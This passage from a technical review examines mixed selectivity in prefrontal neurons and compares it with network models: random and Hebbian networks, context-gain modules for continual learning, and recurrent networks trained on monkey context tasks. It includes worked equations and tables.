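The model has two layers. The first contains ten groups of on-off units: two for the task, four for the identity of the first object and four for the second. Each first-object group has 50 units, each second-object group 60 and each task group 80, because in the recordings more cells were selective for the task than for either object. The second layer represents the prefrontal cortex. Each of its 90 units has a one-in-four chance of connecting to any given input unit, and each connection has a random positive weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through an S-shaped curve.

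Noise enters the model both before the curve and after it, and the noise added after the curve grows with the response. Lindsay and colleagues adjusted both sources until the model's average Fano factor (the variance of a response across trials divided by its mean) matched that of the neurons. They also simulated ten trials per condition so that the significance tests would have similar power.

With these matched settings, the random network had significantly less mixed selectivity than the recorded neurons. It also did not reproduce the moderate specialization and structure in the neurons' preferences. The noiseless reservoir, by contrast, had about three times too many mixed units. Whether random connections produce too much or too little mixing therefore depends on the rest of the model, including its noise.

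Averaging helps explain why mixing is weak in the two-layer network. A second-layer unit receives about a dozen connections from a group of 50 input units. Its strong and weak connections partly even out, so the total weight from the group typically differs from the average by only about a third. The unit therefore responds fairly similarly to all four objects, and noise easily hides the small interactions that remain. If the group were ten times larger, the total weight would typically differ from the average by about a tenth.

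### How Hebbian learning changed the weights

Lindsay and colleagues then added Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. An input that already drives a cell strongly tends to be active when the cell is, so its connection strengthens more than a weak input's does.

*Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014) presents the first version of the model, which moved connections instead of strengthening them. For each unit, the procedure found the task-relevant variable that best characterized the unit's response, then redirected connections, with a set probability, to the input population for that variable. This probability was the only new parameter. With a suitable value, the model reproduced the recorded pattern of selectivity, because rewiring increased mixed selectivity and reduced pure selectivity.

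The 2017 version leaves the connections in place and changes their weights. For each unit, it strengthens the input groups with the largest total weight, then scales down all the unit's weights to restore the original total. This leaves the other groups weaker than before.

It may seem odd that favouring a few inputs increases mixing. Take a unit with one input for each of two stimuli and one for each of two contexts, a threshold of 6 and an output of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the summed input minus the threshold. Suppose its strongest inputs are stimulus A and context 1:

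| Stage | Weights from A, B, context 1, context 2 | Response to A, context 1 | B, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| After learning | 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The total weight is 10 in both rows. Learning spreads the four sums over a wider stretch of the curve, so the curve's bend has more effect. The stimulus effect grows too, but the interaction grows faster, from 21 to 42 percent of the corresponding stimulus contrast. With the same noise, a significance test is now much more likely to detect the interaction.

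Hebbian learning does not increase mixing in every unit. If a unit's two strongest inputs are stimulus A and stimulus B, strengthening both leaves less weight for the contexts, so the unit becomes less sensitive to them. The net effect on the population depends on how many units happen to get their strongest inputs from different variables.

After learning, the model matched the recordings in how much mixed selectivity it had, how the neurons' responses varied across conditions, how selectivity was distributed over the task variables and how strongly preferences clustered. It also matched the noise, but that is less informative because the team had fitted the noise to the data. Of the two styles of Hebbian learning they tried, the simpler, more biologically plausible one fitted better.

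The improved fit is good evidence that inputs to these neurons are not entirely random, but weaker evidence that training on the task made them less random. The learning rule adds two adjustable parameters, and the recordings came from monkeys that already knew both tasks. Some structure may exist before training. *Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons with similar selectivity lay close together even in untrained monkeys.

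Recordings made during learning could distinguish between these explanations. The 2014 model predicts that the degree of rewiring should rise as an animal's performance improves. Existing data only partly fit this prediction. In Dang and colleagues' recordings, training increased nonlinear mixing for location but hardly for shape. Learning the exclusive-or task, by contrast, shifted the balance from the separate variables towards their combination.

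The exclusive-or result also points to the model's lack of a reward signal. Its learning rule strengthens whichever inputs are strong, whether or not the resulting combination is useful. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* describes a reward-dependent Hebbian rule that trained recurrent networks on context-dependent tasks using only delayed rewards and information available at each connection.

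### Testing whether neurons form groups

Random wiring also predicts that preferences should vary continuously from cell to cell, if each neuron draws its inputs independently. In a population with categorical selectivity, preferences fall into distinct groups of neurons with similar response profiles. Varied responses alone do not show that the wiring is random, because a structured circuit can also produce them. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* notes that such variety is common across large mammalian circuits and may tempt researchers to conclude that the circuits are largely random.

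In 2014, Raposo and colleagues introduced a nearest-neighbour test for whether neurons fall into groups with similar preferences. The test represents each neuron as an arrow in a space with one axis for each preference. For each neuron, it finds the few others whose arrows point in the most similar directions and averages the angles to them. The experimenter then compares these averages with those from a simulated population without groups, and consistently smaller angles in the recorded population indicate groups. For example, eight arrows spaced evenly around a circle are each 45 degrees from their nearest neighbour, but if they form two tight bundles of four, each may be only a few degrees from its nearest neighbour.

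Rodent studies reached opposite results on whether neurons form distinct groups. Raposo and colleagues found no such groups in the posterior parietal cortex of rats. In 2019, Hirokawa and colleagues reported distinct groups in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area above the eyes. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes these cells as tuned to confidence and reward. The experiments used different areas and tasks, so the findings do not strictly contradict each other, but each side could cite one of them as typical of the cortex.

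Lindsay and colleagues wanted to apply a similar test to the monkey data but considered the nearest-neighbour method less reliable in spaces with many dimensions. Theirs had seven, from the separate effects of task, first object and second object. They used the Bingham test, which measures whether the arrows favour some axes over others. Its statistic is

S = ½ p(p + 2) · n · (Tr(T²) − 1/p),

where p is the number of dimensions, n is the number of neurons, and T is a matrix that describes how the arrows are spread over the axes. Tr(T²) is the sum of the diagonal entries of T multiplied by itself. If the spread is perfectly even, S is 0. If all 90 neurons lie along a single axis, S is 2,430.

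This statistic can miss groups. Seven equal groups, each aligned with a different axis, would also give S = 0, even though such a population is highly categorical. To guard against this, Lindsay and colleagues ran a second test of uniformity, the Giné–Ajne test, which gave very similar results. They also compared the data with shuffled populations and with artificial ones built from three distinct groups of 30 cells. The analysis left out interactions because the full model would have had 45 dimensions, too many for 90 neurons. It therefore could not detect groups of neurons that prefer the same combination of task and object.

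### Groups in the mouse cortex

Posani, Wang and colleagues have since applied one test across the mouse cortex. Their 2024 study, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used recordings from 43 cortical regions made by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups. The first version of the study covered 13,733 neurons. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covered more than 14,000, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026).

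The mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. In some blocks of trials the pattern appeared on the left 80 percent of the time, and in others it appeared on the right 80 percent of the time. Posani and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with eight variables, including the side and contrast of the pattern, the type of block, the choice, the outcome and several movements. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. They discarded neurons whose activity the variables predicted poorly.

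To look for groups, they used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. K-means will divide any set of points, even a featureless cloud, so the team measured the quality of each division with the silhouette score. For a neuron whose average distance to its own cluster is a and to the nearest other cluster is b, the standard score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the neuron fits well in its cluster, while a score near 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters. The team generated artificial neurons from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and analyzed them in the same way. They needed this comparison because an elongated cloud of points splits into two halves with a fairly good score even if it contains no groups. A region counted as categorical only if the real neurons scored higher than the artificial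 ones.

Among individual regions, only primary sensory areas passed this test. Groups appeared when the team pooled neurons from many regions, because connected regions tended to have similar profiles. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to maps of voter opinion, which show clear clusters from a distance and a mixture of views up close. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, adds, "We're not saying that there are no specialized neurons."

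Grouping also limits dimensionality. If a population consists of three groups of identical neurons, its activity patterns can span at most three directions, however many neurons it contains. Posani and colleagues derived a more general version of this limit and found that the more clustered a region was, the lower its dimensionality. Dimensionality, measured with principal component analysis, rose from sensory to cognitive regions. Von Nicolai and colleagues had reported the opposite trend in monkeys that categorized shape, motion and colour.

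The trend also depended on the estimator. A linear readout could perform more than 90 percent of the possible classifications in every region, including those where neurons formed groups. A region can therefore have categorical selectivity and still support flexible readout. This measure also did not distinguish the mouse's frontal areas from its sensory areas.

Anne Churchland of the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped to produce the recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organize because axons do not have to find precise targets. This fits the idea that random wiring is an easy starting point. But the absence of detectable groups does not prove that the wiring is random. Learning can strengthen inputs differently in each neuron and leave a continuous spread of preferences, and a small group may go unnoticed because the survey recorded only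 about 320 neurons per region on average. Trained artificial networks can also develop specialized units, so learning could push a population toward either mixed or specialized responses.

### What mouse data can reveal about monkeys

The mouse results make it hard to argue that mammalian cortex generally sorts its neurons into functional groups. They also allow regions to be compared consistently, unlike monkey experiments that used different tasks and methods. They are less direct evidence about the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex, because anatomists disagree about which mouse areas, if any, correspond to it, and because a grouping that exists only in primates would not show up in mice.

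The task also limits the mouse experiment. The blocks changed how often the pattern appeared on each side, but not the correct response to it. The mice always had to turn the wheel the same way for a pattern on the left. The monkeys in the reversal task had to give opposite responses to the same object, so their neurons had to combine object and pairing in a way that the mouse task never required. The eight-number profiles also measured only the separate effect of each variable, so they could have missed groups of neurons defined by how they responded to interactions between variables.

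For monkeys, the closest evidence is still the 90 neurons that Lindsay and colleagues analyzed, whose preferences were more structured than random wiring would produce. Posani and colleagues found little grouping in the mouse's frontal regions, but they tested whether neurons form distinct clusters, whereas the Bingham test can also detect a continuous population that favours some directions. The monkey neurons could therefore be non-random without forming distinct clusters. Fusi told the Zuckerman Institute that his team is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech to find out whether human neurons behave like those of mice.

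## A context module that multiplies unit responses

In the random network that Lindsay and colleagues compared with monkey neurons, each unit adds up signals about the task and the objects, then applies its output curve. In *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead used context to multiply each unit's response, in a layer of 5,000 units placed between an image-recognition network and a classifier. They modelled this layer on the prefrontal cortex and found mixed selectivity in it. In the journal version, *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2019), they named the layer and the part that controls it the context-dependent processing (CDP) module.

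### One classifier for 40 questions about a face

The task used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for 40 attributes such as male, smiling or attractive. On each trial, the network answered a yes-or-no question about one attribute of a photograph. That attribute was the context, so the same face could require "yes" in one context and "no" in another. The network learned to answer the 40 questions one after another.

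A standard image network, ResNet50, first turned each photograph into a list of 2,048 features. F. Zeng and colleagues had already trained the network on the face images with a conventional multi-task procedure, so the features probably contained most of what the later tasks needed.

A linear classifier cannot answer all 40 questions if the context only adds a term to its weighted sum. That term raises or lowers every face's score by the same amount, so the face that scores highest for "smiling" would also score highest for "male". The module avoids this by giving unit i the response

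y_i = c_i · max(0, w_i·F).

The input weights w_i are random and never change. The gain c_i is zero or more and depends on the context. If the classifier gives unit i a weight of v_i, the unit contributes v_i · c_i · max(0, w_i·F) to the score. Changing the gain therefore has the same effect as changing the classifier weight. One stored set of weights can act as 40 different classifiers, although no gain can reverse a weight's sign.

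Zeng and colleagues report that the network's average accuracy was 90.38 percent, very close to that of a network with 40 separate classifiers. Two smooth output curves gave similar accuracies, 90.93 and 90.05 percent, so rectification was not essential.

### Learning a new task without losing the old ones

Training a network on one task after another usually causes catastrophic forgetting, because the weight changes for a new task disrupt the answers to earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues prevent this with a rule called orthogonal weights modification. If a unit's weights change by Δw, its weighted sum for an old input x changes by Δw·x, which is zero when Δw is at right angles to x. The rule takes the change that ordinary training would make and multiplies it by P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ. The columns of A are the earlier inputs, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant that keeps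 the calculation stable. This removes nearly all of the change that would alter the unit's responses to earlier inputs. For example, if the only earlier input was (1, 0), a proposed change of (0.3, 0.2) becomes approximately (0, 0.2). The network can update P as it goes, so it does not have to store its earlier inputs.

The rule alone is not enough when a new task uses the same faces as an old one. The classifier would receive the same patterns in both tasks, and the rule would block the changes that the new task needs. The context module changes each face's pattern from task to task, so the classifier's weights can change in directions that the rule does not yet protect.

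### Random gains and trained gains

The two versions of the paper set the gains differently. In the preprint, Zeng and colleagues drew 5,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 as the gains for each task and trained only the classifier's weights. In the article, they added an encoder, a layer of trainable weights that converts the task's name into gains. The encoder receives the name as a word vector, a list of 200 numbers that reflects how people use the word.

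Both versions came close to the accuracy of 40 separate classifiers. With random gains, about 20 faces were enough to learn to tell men from women, but harder attributes such as attractiveness took about 100. With the encoder, about 20 faces were enough for both kinds of attribute. The encoder's trained gains may account for the difference.

The encoder could also learn to distinguish the context signal from noise. In a test with four tasks, Zeng and colleagues fed it the signal together with random noise of the same mean and variance, and sometimes swapped the positions of the two inputs between tasks. However, the network still received the context signal on every training trial.

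Zeng and colleagues motivate the module by citing the prefrontal cortex's ability to select the sensory features most relevant to the current task. Random gains cannot provide this selection because they are unrelated to the task. In the preprint's network, feature selection depends entirely on the classifier's weights.

### The evidence for mixed selectivity

For the selectivity analysis, Zeng and colleagues chose two tasks, judging whether a face was attractive and whether it was smiling. About half of the faces had each attribute, and the two attributes were only weakly correlated. The team ran 19,962 test images through the network, which classified about 90 percent of them correctly in both tasks. They counted a unit as active if its response exceeded the average activity of all units across the correctly classified images.

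They then show three example units. One was sensitive to the task, one to a facial attribute, and one to combinations of task and attribute and of different attributes. They do not report how many of the 5,000 units fell into each class, how strong the effects were or whether an interaction passed a statistical test. They did not run the same analysis on recorded neurons, and they base the comparison with the prefrontal cortex on citations, including the 2013 analysis by Rigotti and colleagues.

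The preprint contains the same analysis and the same three types of unit. In that version, Zeng and colleagues set both the input weights and the gains at random and kept them fixed, so learning within the module cannot have produced any of the three types.

### Why multiplication is enough

Take one unit with gains c₁ and c₂ in two contexts, and call its rectified responses to two stimuli g_a and g_b. Its four responses are c₁g_a, c₁g_b, c₂g_a and c₂g_b. The difference of differences is

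(c₁g_a − c₁g_b) − (c₂g_a − c₂g_b) = (c₁ − c₂)(g_a − g_b).

This is zero only if the gains are equal or the unit responds equally to both stimuli. Every other unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The result also holds for averages over many images, because the gain is the same for every image in a context.

Whether a unit looks sensitive to context, to an attribute or to their combination depends on the sizes of the two brackets and on the threshold. These three imaginary units count as active above 0.3:

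| Gains c₁, c₂ | Responses g_a, g_b | a, context 1 | b, context 1 | a, context 2 | b, context 2 | Interaction | Active for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | both stimuli, context 1 only |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | a, in both contexts |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.56 | a, context 1 only |

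The table reproduces all three published types with arbitrary numbers and no training. All three units have an interaction, including the two that look purely selective after thresholding. Sensitivity to combinations of different attributes, such as attractive and smiling, can arise instead from the random input weights and the rectification, and would be there without any context signal.

The preprint's random gains usually produce a modest interaction. If both gains are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the larger is more than twice the smaller in half of all units. A typical unit therefore resembles the imaginary doubling neuron. In a real recording, a significance test would often miss that neuron's interaction because of noise. The module has no such noise, so a count of its mixed units would not be comparable with a count of mixed neurons.

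Multiplication also restricts which units can occur. A noiseless unit of this kind can never be exactly linear mixed. To have no interaction it needs equal gains, which removes the effect of context, or equal responses to the stimuli, which removes the effect of the stimulus. Its interaction also cannot be larger than either separate effect. Adding up the four responses with the appropriate signs gives

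stimulus effect = (c₁ + c₂)(g_a − g_b) and context effect = (c₁ − c₂)(g_a + g_b).

Since gains and rectified responses are never negative, each of these is at least as large in magnitude as (c₁ − c₂)(g_a − g_b). So a neuron with a strong interaction and no separate effects, such as one that signals only whether two stimuli match, cannot be a unit of this type.

The formula also does not account for activity before a stimulus appears. With no input features, every response in the layer is zero regardless of the gains, but about half of the neurons that Asaad and colleagues recorded in 2000 already distinguished the tasks before the stimulus. The encoder's outputs do carry a context signal when no face is shown, so the module would match these recordings better if those outputs were also counted as prefrontal units.

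### How far a change of context moves a pattern

A change of context alters the whole population pattern. One way to measure the change is the cosine of the angle between one face's patterns in two contexts. If the gains are c_i in one context and c′_i in the other, and g_i is unit i's rectified response to the face, then

cosine = Σ c_i c′_i g_i² / √(Σ c_i² g_i² · Σ c′_i² g_i²).

In the preprint's network the gains are independent of each other and of the face. With thousands of units, each sum is close to its expected value. The average of c_i c′_i is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the average of c_i² for a uniform number between 0 and 1 is ⅓. The g_i² terms cancel, so the cosine is about

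¼ / ⅓ = 0.75.

This corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. With 5,000 units, random variation changes the cosine by only about 0.01, so the two patterns are quite similar. The part of the new pattern at right angles to a single earlier pattern has about 66 percent of the new pattern's length. The rule that protects earlier tasks allows learning only in this part, which shrinks further when many faces are protected.

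The value of 0.75 applies only to uniform random gains. For other independent gains, the cosine is about 1/(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean, so more variable gains move the patterns further apart. Trained gains need not be independent. If two task names have similar word vectors, the encoder may give them similar gains, which would keep the patterns closer together.

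Zeng and colleagues describe the change as a rotation of the sensory input space. A rigid rotation preserves every distance and angle between patterns, but multiplying each unit's response by its own gain generally does not. Suppose two units respond to face A with (1, 1) and to face B with (1, 0), so the patterns are 45 degrees apart. Gains of 0.2 and 1 change them to (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0), which are 79 degrees apart.

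The argument for a rotation includes rescaling the gains so that a face's pattern keeps the same length in each context, but the scaling factor depends on the face. A rigid rotation must be the same for all faces. The rescaling shows only that some rotation exists for each face, because any pattern can be rotated into any other of equal length.

The description is more accurate for random gains than this example suggests. If there are thousands of gains, all independent of the faces, the distortions mostly average out, and the angle between two faces is nearly the same in every context. Trained gains could distort the arrangement systematically. For the task of judging smiles, for instance, high gains for units that distinguish smiling from serious faces would help the classifier by pushing those two groups apart, which a rotation could not do.

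Random gains also produce both high dimensionality and cross-condition generalization, a combination that Bernardi and colleagues reported in prefrontal recordings. The difference between two faces' patterns changes with context just as a single pattern does, so the parallelism score for the faces is also about 0.75. If both faces drive the layer about equally strongly, a readout trained to tell them apart in one context will usually work in another. The patterns also generally span as many independent directions as there are combinations of face and context, provided the layer has many more units than combinations. A network can therefore have both properties without having learned anything about the tasks.

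### Context never reorders a unit's preferences

Recordings can test a prediction of this module. If a unit responds more to stimulus a than to stimulus b in one context, then g_a is greater than g_b. Multiplying both by another gain cannot reverse their order, because gains are never negative, though a gain of zero silences the unit and makes the two responses equal. A unit that prefers smiling faces in one task can therefore respond more weakly to them in another task, or not at all, but it cannot prefer serious faces there.

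Some recorded cells fit this prediction. For example, Asaad and colleagues (2000) found cells that responded clearly to an object in only one task. Dang and colleagues (2022) also found that reversed or shifted preferences were relatively rare among the prefrontal neurons they studied.

Other cells reverse their preference when the context changes, which a single layer of gains cannot produce. The saccade cells from the 1998 reversal experiment prefer object A under one pairing and object B under the other. Neurons that signal a match reverse their preference between test stimuli when the remembered sample category changes. In the exclusive-or task of Wójcik and colleagues, a cell that responds only to the rewarded combinations prefers the square after blue and the diamond after green. Learning moved the population towards such cells.

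The layer as a whole can still solve the reversal task. Suppose unit 1 responds only to object A and unit 2 only to object B, and both respond with 1 before the gain acts:

| Condition | Gain of unit 1 | Gain of unit 2 | Response of unit 1 | Response of unit 2 | Sum | Saccade if right means above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | right |
| B, original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | left |
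| A, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | left |
| B, reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | right |

Neither unit changes its preference, but their sum does. A neuron that receives input from both would respond like the saccade cells in the recordings. In the network of Zeng and colleagues, the corresponding signal appears after the module, in the classifier's output. The recorded cells that reverse their preference are therefore consistent with gains as one stage of the computation, though they are evidence that the recorded population includes more than that stage.

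Gains can also reorder a cell's preferences if they affect only some of its inputs. *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* describes a model based on findings that input from the mediodorsal thalamus, a deep brain structure connected to the prefrontal cortex, multiplies the strength of connections between cortical neurons. Suppose a cell receives direct sensory input of 3 for A and 1 for B, and its neighbours can add 0 for A and 4 for B. The cell prefers A by 3 to 1 when the connections from its neighbours are switched off, and B by 5 to 3 when they are switched on.

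A test of the prediction should count a cell as reversing its preference between two stimuli only if its responses to them differ reliably in both contexts, in opposite directions. Comparing average firing rates alone is not enough, because if the cell responds equally to both stimuli in one context, noise will reverse the order of the averages about half the time. A reliable reversal would rule out a pure gain for that cell, whereas finding no reversals in a small sample would be weak support for the module.

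### Switching units off at random

Other networks use context to decide which units take part in a task. *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) introduced *context-dependent gating*, which silences 80 percent of the hidden units in each task and leaves the rest unchanged, so the gains are 0 or 1. The method picks the silenced units at random for each task and keeps them the same in training and testing.

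The main purpose is to prevent forgetting. Masse and colleagues tested it on 100 versions of a task in which the network classifies handwritten digits. Each version scrambled the pixels in its own way, so the network had to learn the digits anew. They combined gating with weight stabilization, which makes it costly for training to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With one stabilization method, called synaptic intelligence, the average accuracies were:

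| Method | Accuracy over 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% |
| Stabilization alone | 82.3% |
| Stabilization and context as an extra input | 89.6% |
| Stabilization, context input and five separate subnetworks | 93.1% |
| Stabilization and gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone reached 97.1 percent accuracy over the first ten tasks, but later tasks reused units and overwrote earlier learning. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) likewise finds gating uncompetitive alone but very effective when combined with stabilization. Over 500 tasks, the combination reached 90.7 percent accuracy, compared with 54.9 percent for stabilization alone.

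Random silencing also produces mixed units by design. For any two tasks, 4 percent of units are on in both, 32 percent are on in only one, and 64 percent are off in both. About 89 percent of the units that are on in at least one task are therefore on in only one. In the first hidden layer, such a unit has an interaction of task and image if it distinguishes two images. If both tasks presented the same image, the two patterns that image produced in that layer would have an expected cosine of 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the uniform gains.

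Zeng and colleagues object that this method needs the same context information in testing as in training, which they consider rarely available in practice. Their own module also needs a context signal, but they argue that any task with context-dependent answers provides one. The monkeys' reversal task is a counterexample, because nothing on the screen indicated the current pairing. Artificial networks have also had difficulty inferring the context, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) instead makes the gates depend on the network's own ongoing activity rather than on an outside cue.

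### A prefrontal layer that controls other units

In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022) treat the prefrontal cortex as the source of the gains. Their network learned the ranks of 16 imaginary people, arranged in a four-by-four grid of popularity and competence. On each trial it received two faces and a cue for one of these dimensions, and chose the person who ranked higher on it. A "prefrontal" layer multiplied the 128 hidden units by a control signal that switched on one half for popularity and the other half for competence. The team set this signal by hand and did not train the prefrontal layer.

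The network retained both dimensions with the control signal, but without it forgot the first while learning the second. The signal also shrank differences along the dimension irrelevant to each trial. The two halves do not overlap, so the patterns a given input produces in the two contexts have a cosine of zero, and every hidden unit that distinguishes faces has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

However, these mixed units are outside the layer that represents the prefrontal cortex. That layer carries only the context, so its units have pure selectivity. In the CDP module, the prefrontal layer instead contains the units whose responses change. The same multiplication can therefore predict either mixed or pure context neurons in prefrontal recordings, depending on which part of the network represents the prefrontal cortex. Monkey recordings contain both kinds, so a realistic model probably needs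 the context units and the units whose responses they multiply in the same area.

Russin and colleagues also made the control signal persist from trial to trial. With a full-strength signal, this persistence harmed learning when the two dimensions alternated at random, but not when they came in blocks. Reducing the signal to a tenth of its strength removed the harm, which they interpret as a trade-off between strong control and easy switching. The harm disappeared completely because their formula subtracts 0.1 from the previous signal before carrying it over. A signal of 1 therefore leaves 0.9 after a switch and keeps the wrong half of the units almost fully active, while a signal of 0.1 leaves nothing.

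### Gates that develop through Hebbian learning

A network can also learn its context weights. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a network to judge the horizontal position of a blurred spot in one task and its vertical position in the other. After each ordinary training step, they applied Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule that strengthened connections between the active context input and the active hidden units. The rule also includes a decay that stops the weights from growing without limit.

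With only two tasks, the context signal is the largest source of variation in the mean-subtracted inputs. Oja's rule finds the direction of greatest variation, so a hidden unit gets a positive weight from one context and a negative weight from the other, which switches it off in that other context. The network then learned the two tasks in successive blocks without forgetting the first, and it did the same when the team set the context weights by hand.

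To get this result, Flesch and colleagues had to balance the rates of the two learning steps. Longer blocks led to more forgetting, though still less than without the Hebbian step. The researchers also made the context signal "sluggish" by mixing it with signals from earlier trials. With both the Hebbian step and the sluggish signal, the network performed better after blocked than after interleaved training, as human participants had on a similar task. This supports the model as an account of human behaviour, but many different circuits could produce the same behaviour.

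Here the context adds to a unit's input before rectification instead of multiplying its output:

r = max(0, w·x + u_k),

where u_k is the weight from context k. Like a gain, this never reorders preferences, because the context shifts the input for every stimulus by the same amount. The fixed-preference prediction therefore cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. The sizes of the responses can. Suppose three stimuli produce responses of 4, 3 and 1. Halving the gain changes them to 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which keeps their ratios. Subtracting 2 from the input changes them to 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the difference between the two stronger responses and silences the weakest. If all the responses stay above zero, the additive unit is linear mixed, which a unit with a changing gain can never be.

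| Network | How context acts | What sets the gains or context weights | Cosine for one stimulus in two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, preprint | multiplies by 0 to 1 | chance | about 0.75 |
| Zeng and colleagues, article | multiplies by 0 or more | trained encoder | depends on the learned gains |
| Masse and colleagues | multiplies by 0 or 1 | chance | about 0.2 in the first hidden layer |
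| Russin and colleagues | multiplies by 0 or 1 | designer | 0 without persistence |
| Flesch and colleagues | adds before rectification | Hebbian learning with ordinary training | near 0 where gating is complete |

### A comparison with the mouse prefrontal cortex

*Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration* (Shi, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with recordings from 2,306 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of ten mice. The mice sorted striped patterns by stripe width under one rule and by stripe orientation under the other. The analysis included only stimuli that required the same response under both rules, so differences in movement were less likely to be mistaken for effects of context.

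For each rule, the team ranked the neurons by average firing rate and took the top 100. The two groups shared 32 percent of their neurons. When the team shuffled trials between the rules, the overlap was 61 percent, so the rule changed which neurons were most active. But if the two rankings had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only about 4 percent. The neurons were therefore far from forming the fully separate groups that Russin and colleagues built into their network.

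An overlap of this size could arise without learned groups of neurons. In a layer of 2,306 rectified units with normally distributed inputs and uniform random gains, about 39 percent of the 100 units that respond most to an image would remain in the top 100 after a change of context. Noise would reduce the overlap further. The mice also took several sessions to learn a new rule, so the recordings under the two rules were probably days apart. Slow changes in the neurons' activity over that time could also have reduced the overlap, and shuffling trials between the rules does not control for those changes.

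Shi and colleagues then trained spiking networks, whose units build up input over time and emit a pulse when it crosses a threshold. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones when they learned new classes of images in stages, and their most active units overlapped less between stages. Adding thresholds to an ordinary network improved its memory but barely reduced the overlap. The overlap fell to about the level in the spiking networks only when the ordinary network's units also carried activity over from one moment to the next.

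Timing mattered in the mice too. A classifier identified the rule more accurately from consecutive moments of activity than from the same number of scattered ones, and shuffling the consecutive moments reduced its accuracy. The CDP module gives one fixed response to each face, so it cannot reproduce these effects of timing.

The mice and the networks still match only loosely. The mice saw the same patterns under both rules, but each stage of the networks' training introduced new classes of images, so some of the separation in the networks may come from the images. The overlap analysis also used each neuron's average rate under a rule, which does not show whether the neuron preferred the same patterns under both rules. A neuron that halved all its responses and one that reversed its preferences could have the same pair of averages.

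## Recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' tasks

The mice and networks that Shi and colleagues compared had done different tasks. A network trained on the animals' own task allows a closer comparison, because researchers can apply the same analysis to units and neurons in the same conditions. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues made such a comparison in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), using a task in which the context determined which feature of a picture mattered.

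Two monkeys watched a cloud of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered with a saccade to one of two targets. Motion and colour varied independently, so the same dots could require opposite saccades in the two contexts. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

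Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye fields. They analyzed 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons recorded together on one electrode. Most responses mixed signals about choice, context, motion and colour, and they varied continuously instead of falling into distinct groups. The team therefore studied the pattern of activity across the population. They kept its first 12 principal components and used regression to find one direction for each of the four variables.

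### Irrelevant input still reaches the prefrontal cortex

Motion signals in the prefrontal cortex were somewhat weaker when the monkeys judged colour and motion was irrelevant. But strong irrelevant motion still moved the population pattern further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, even though it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices and the weaker relevant motion had a large effect. These recordings do not fit a common account of attention, in which the brain filters out irrelevant features in the sensory areas. If that account were right, motion should barely affect the prefrontal cortex while the monkey judges colour.

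Mante and colleagues also ruled out two accounts in which the cortex selects the input by changing directions. It could turn the motion direction towards the choice direction only when motion matters, or turn the choice direction towards the motion direction. In the recordings, both directions stayed much the same across contexts. This result held for motion in both monkeys, but for colour in only one. In the other monkey, the colour signal closely resembled the choice signal, so the data could not distinguish between the accounts. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) also reports that the prefrontal cortex carries both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

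The stable directions are also relevant to whether the mixing is linear or nonlinear. If motion changes a neuron's firing rate by the same amount in both contexts, the neuron has linear mixed selectivity. A neuron that follows the choice has an interaction between motion and context, because motion determines the choice in one context and hardly affects it in the other.

### How recurrent dynamics can select an input

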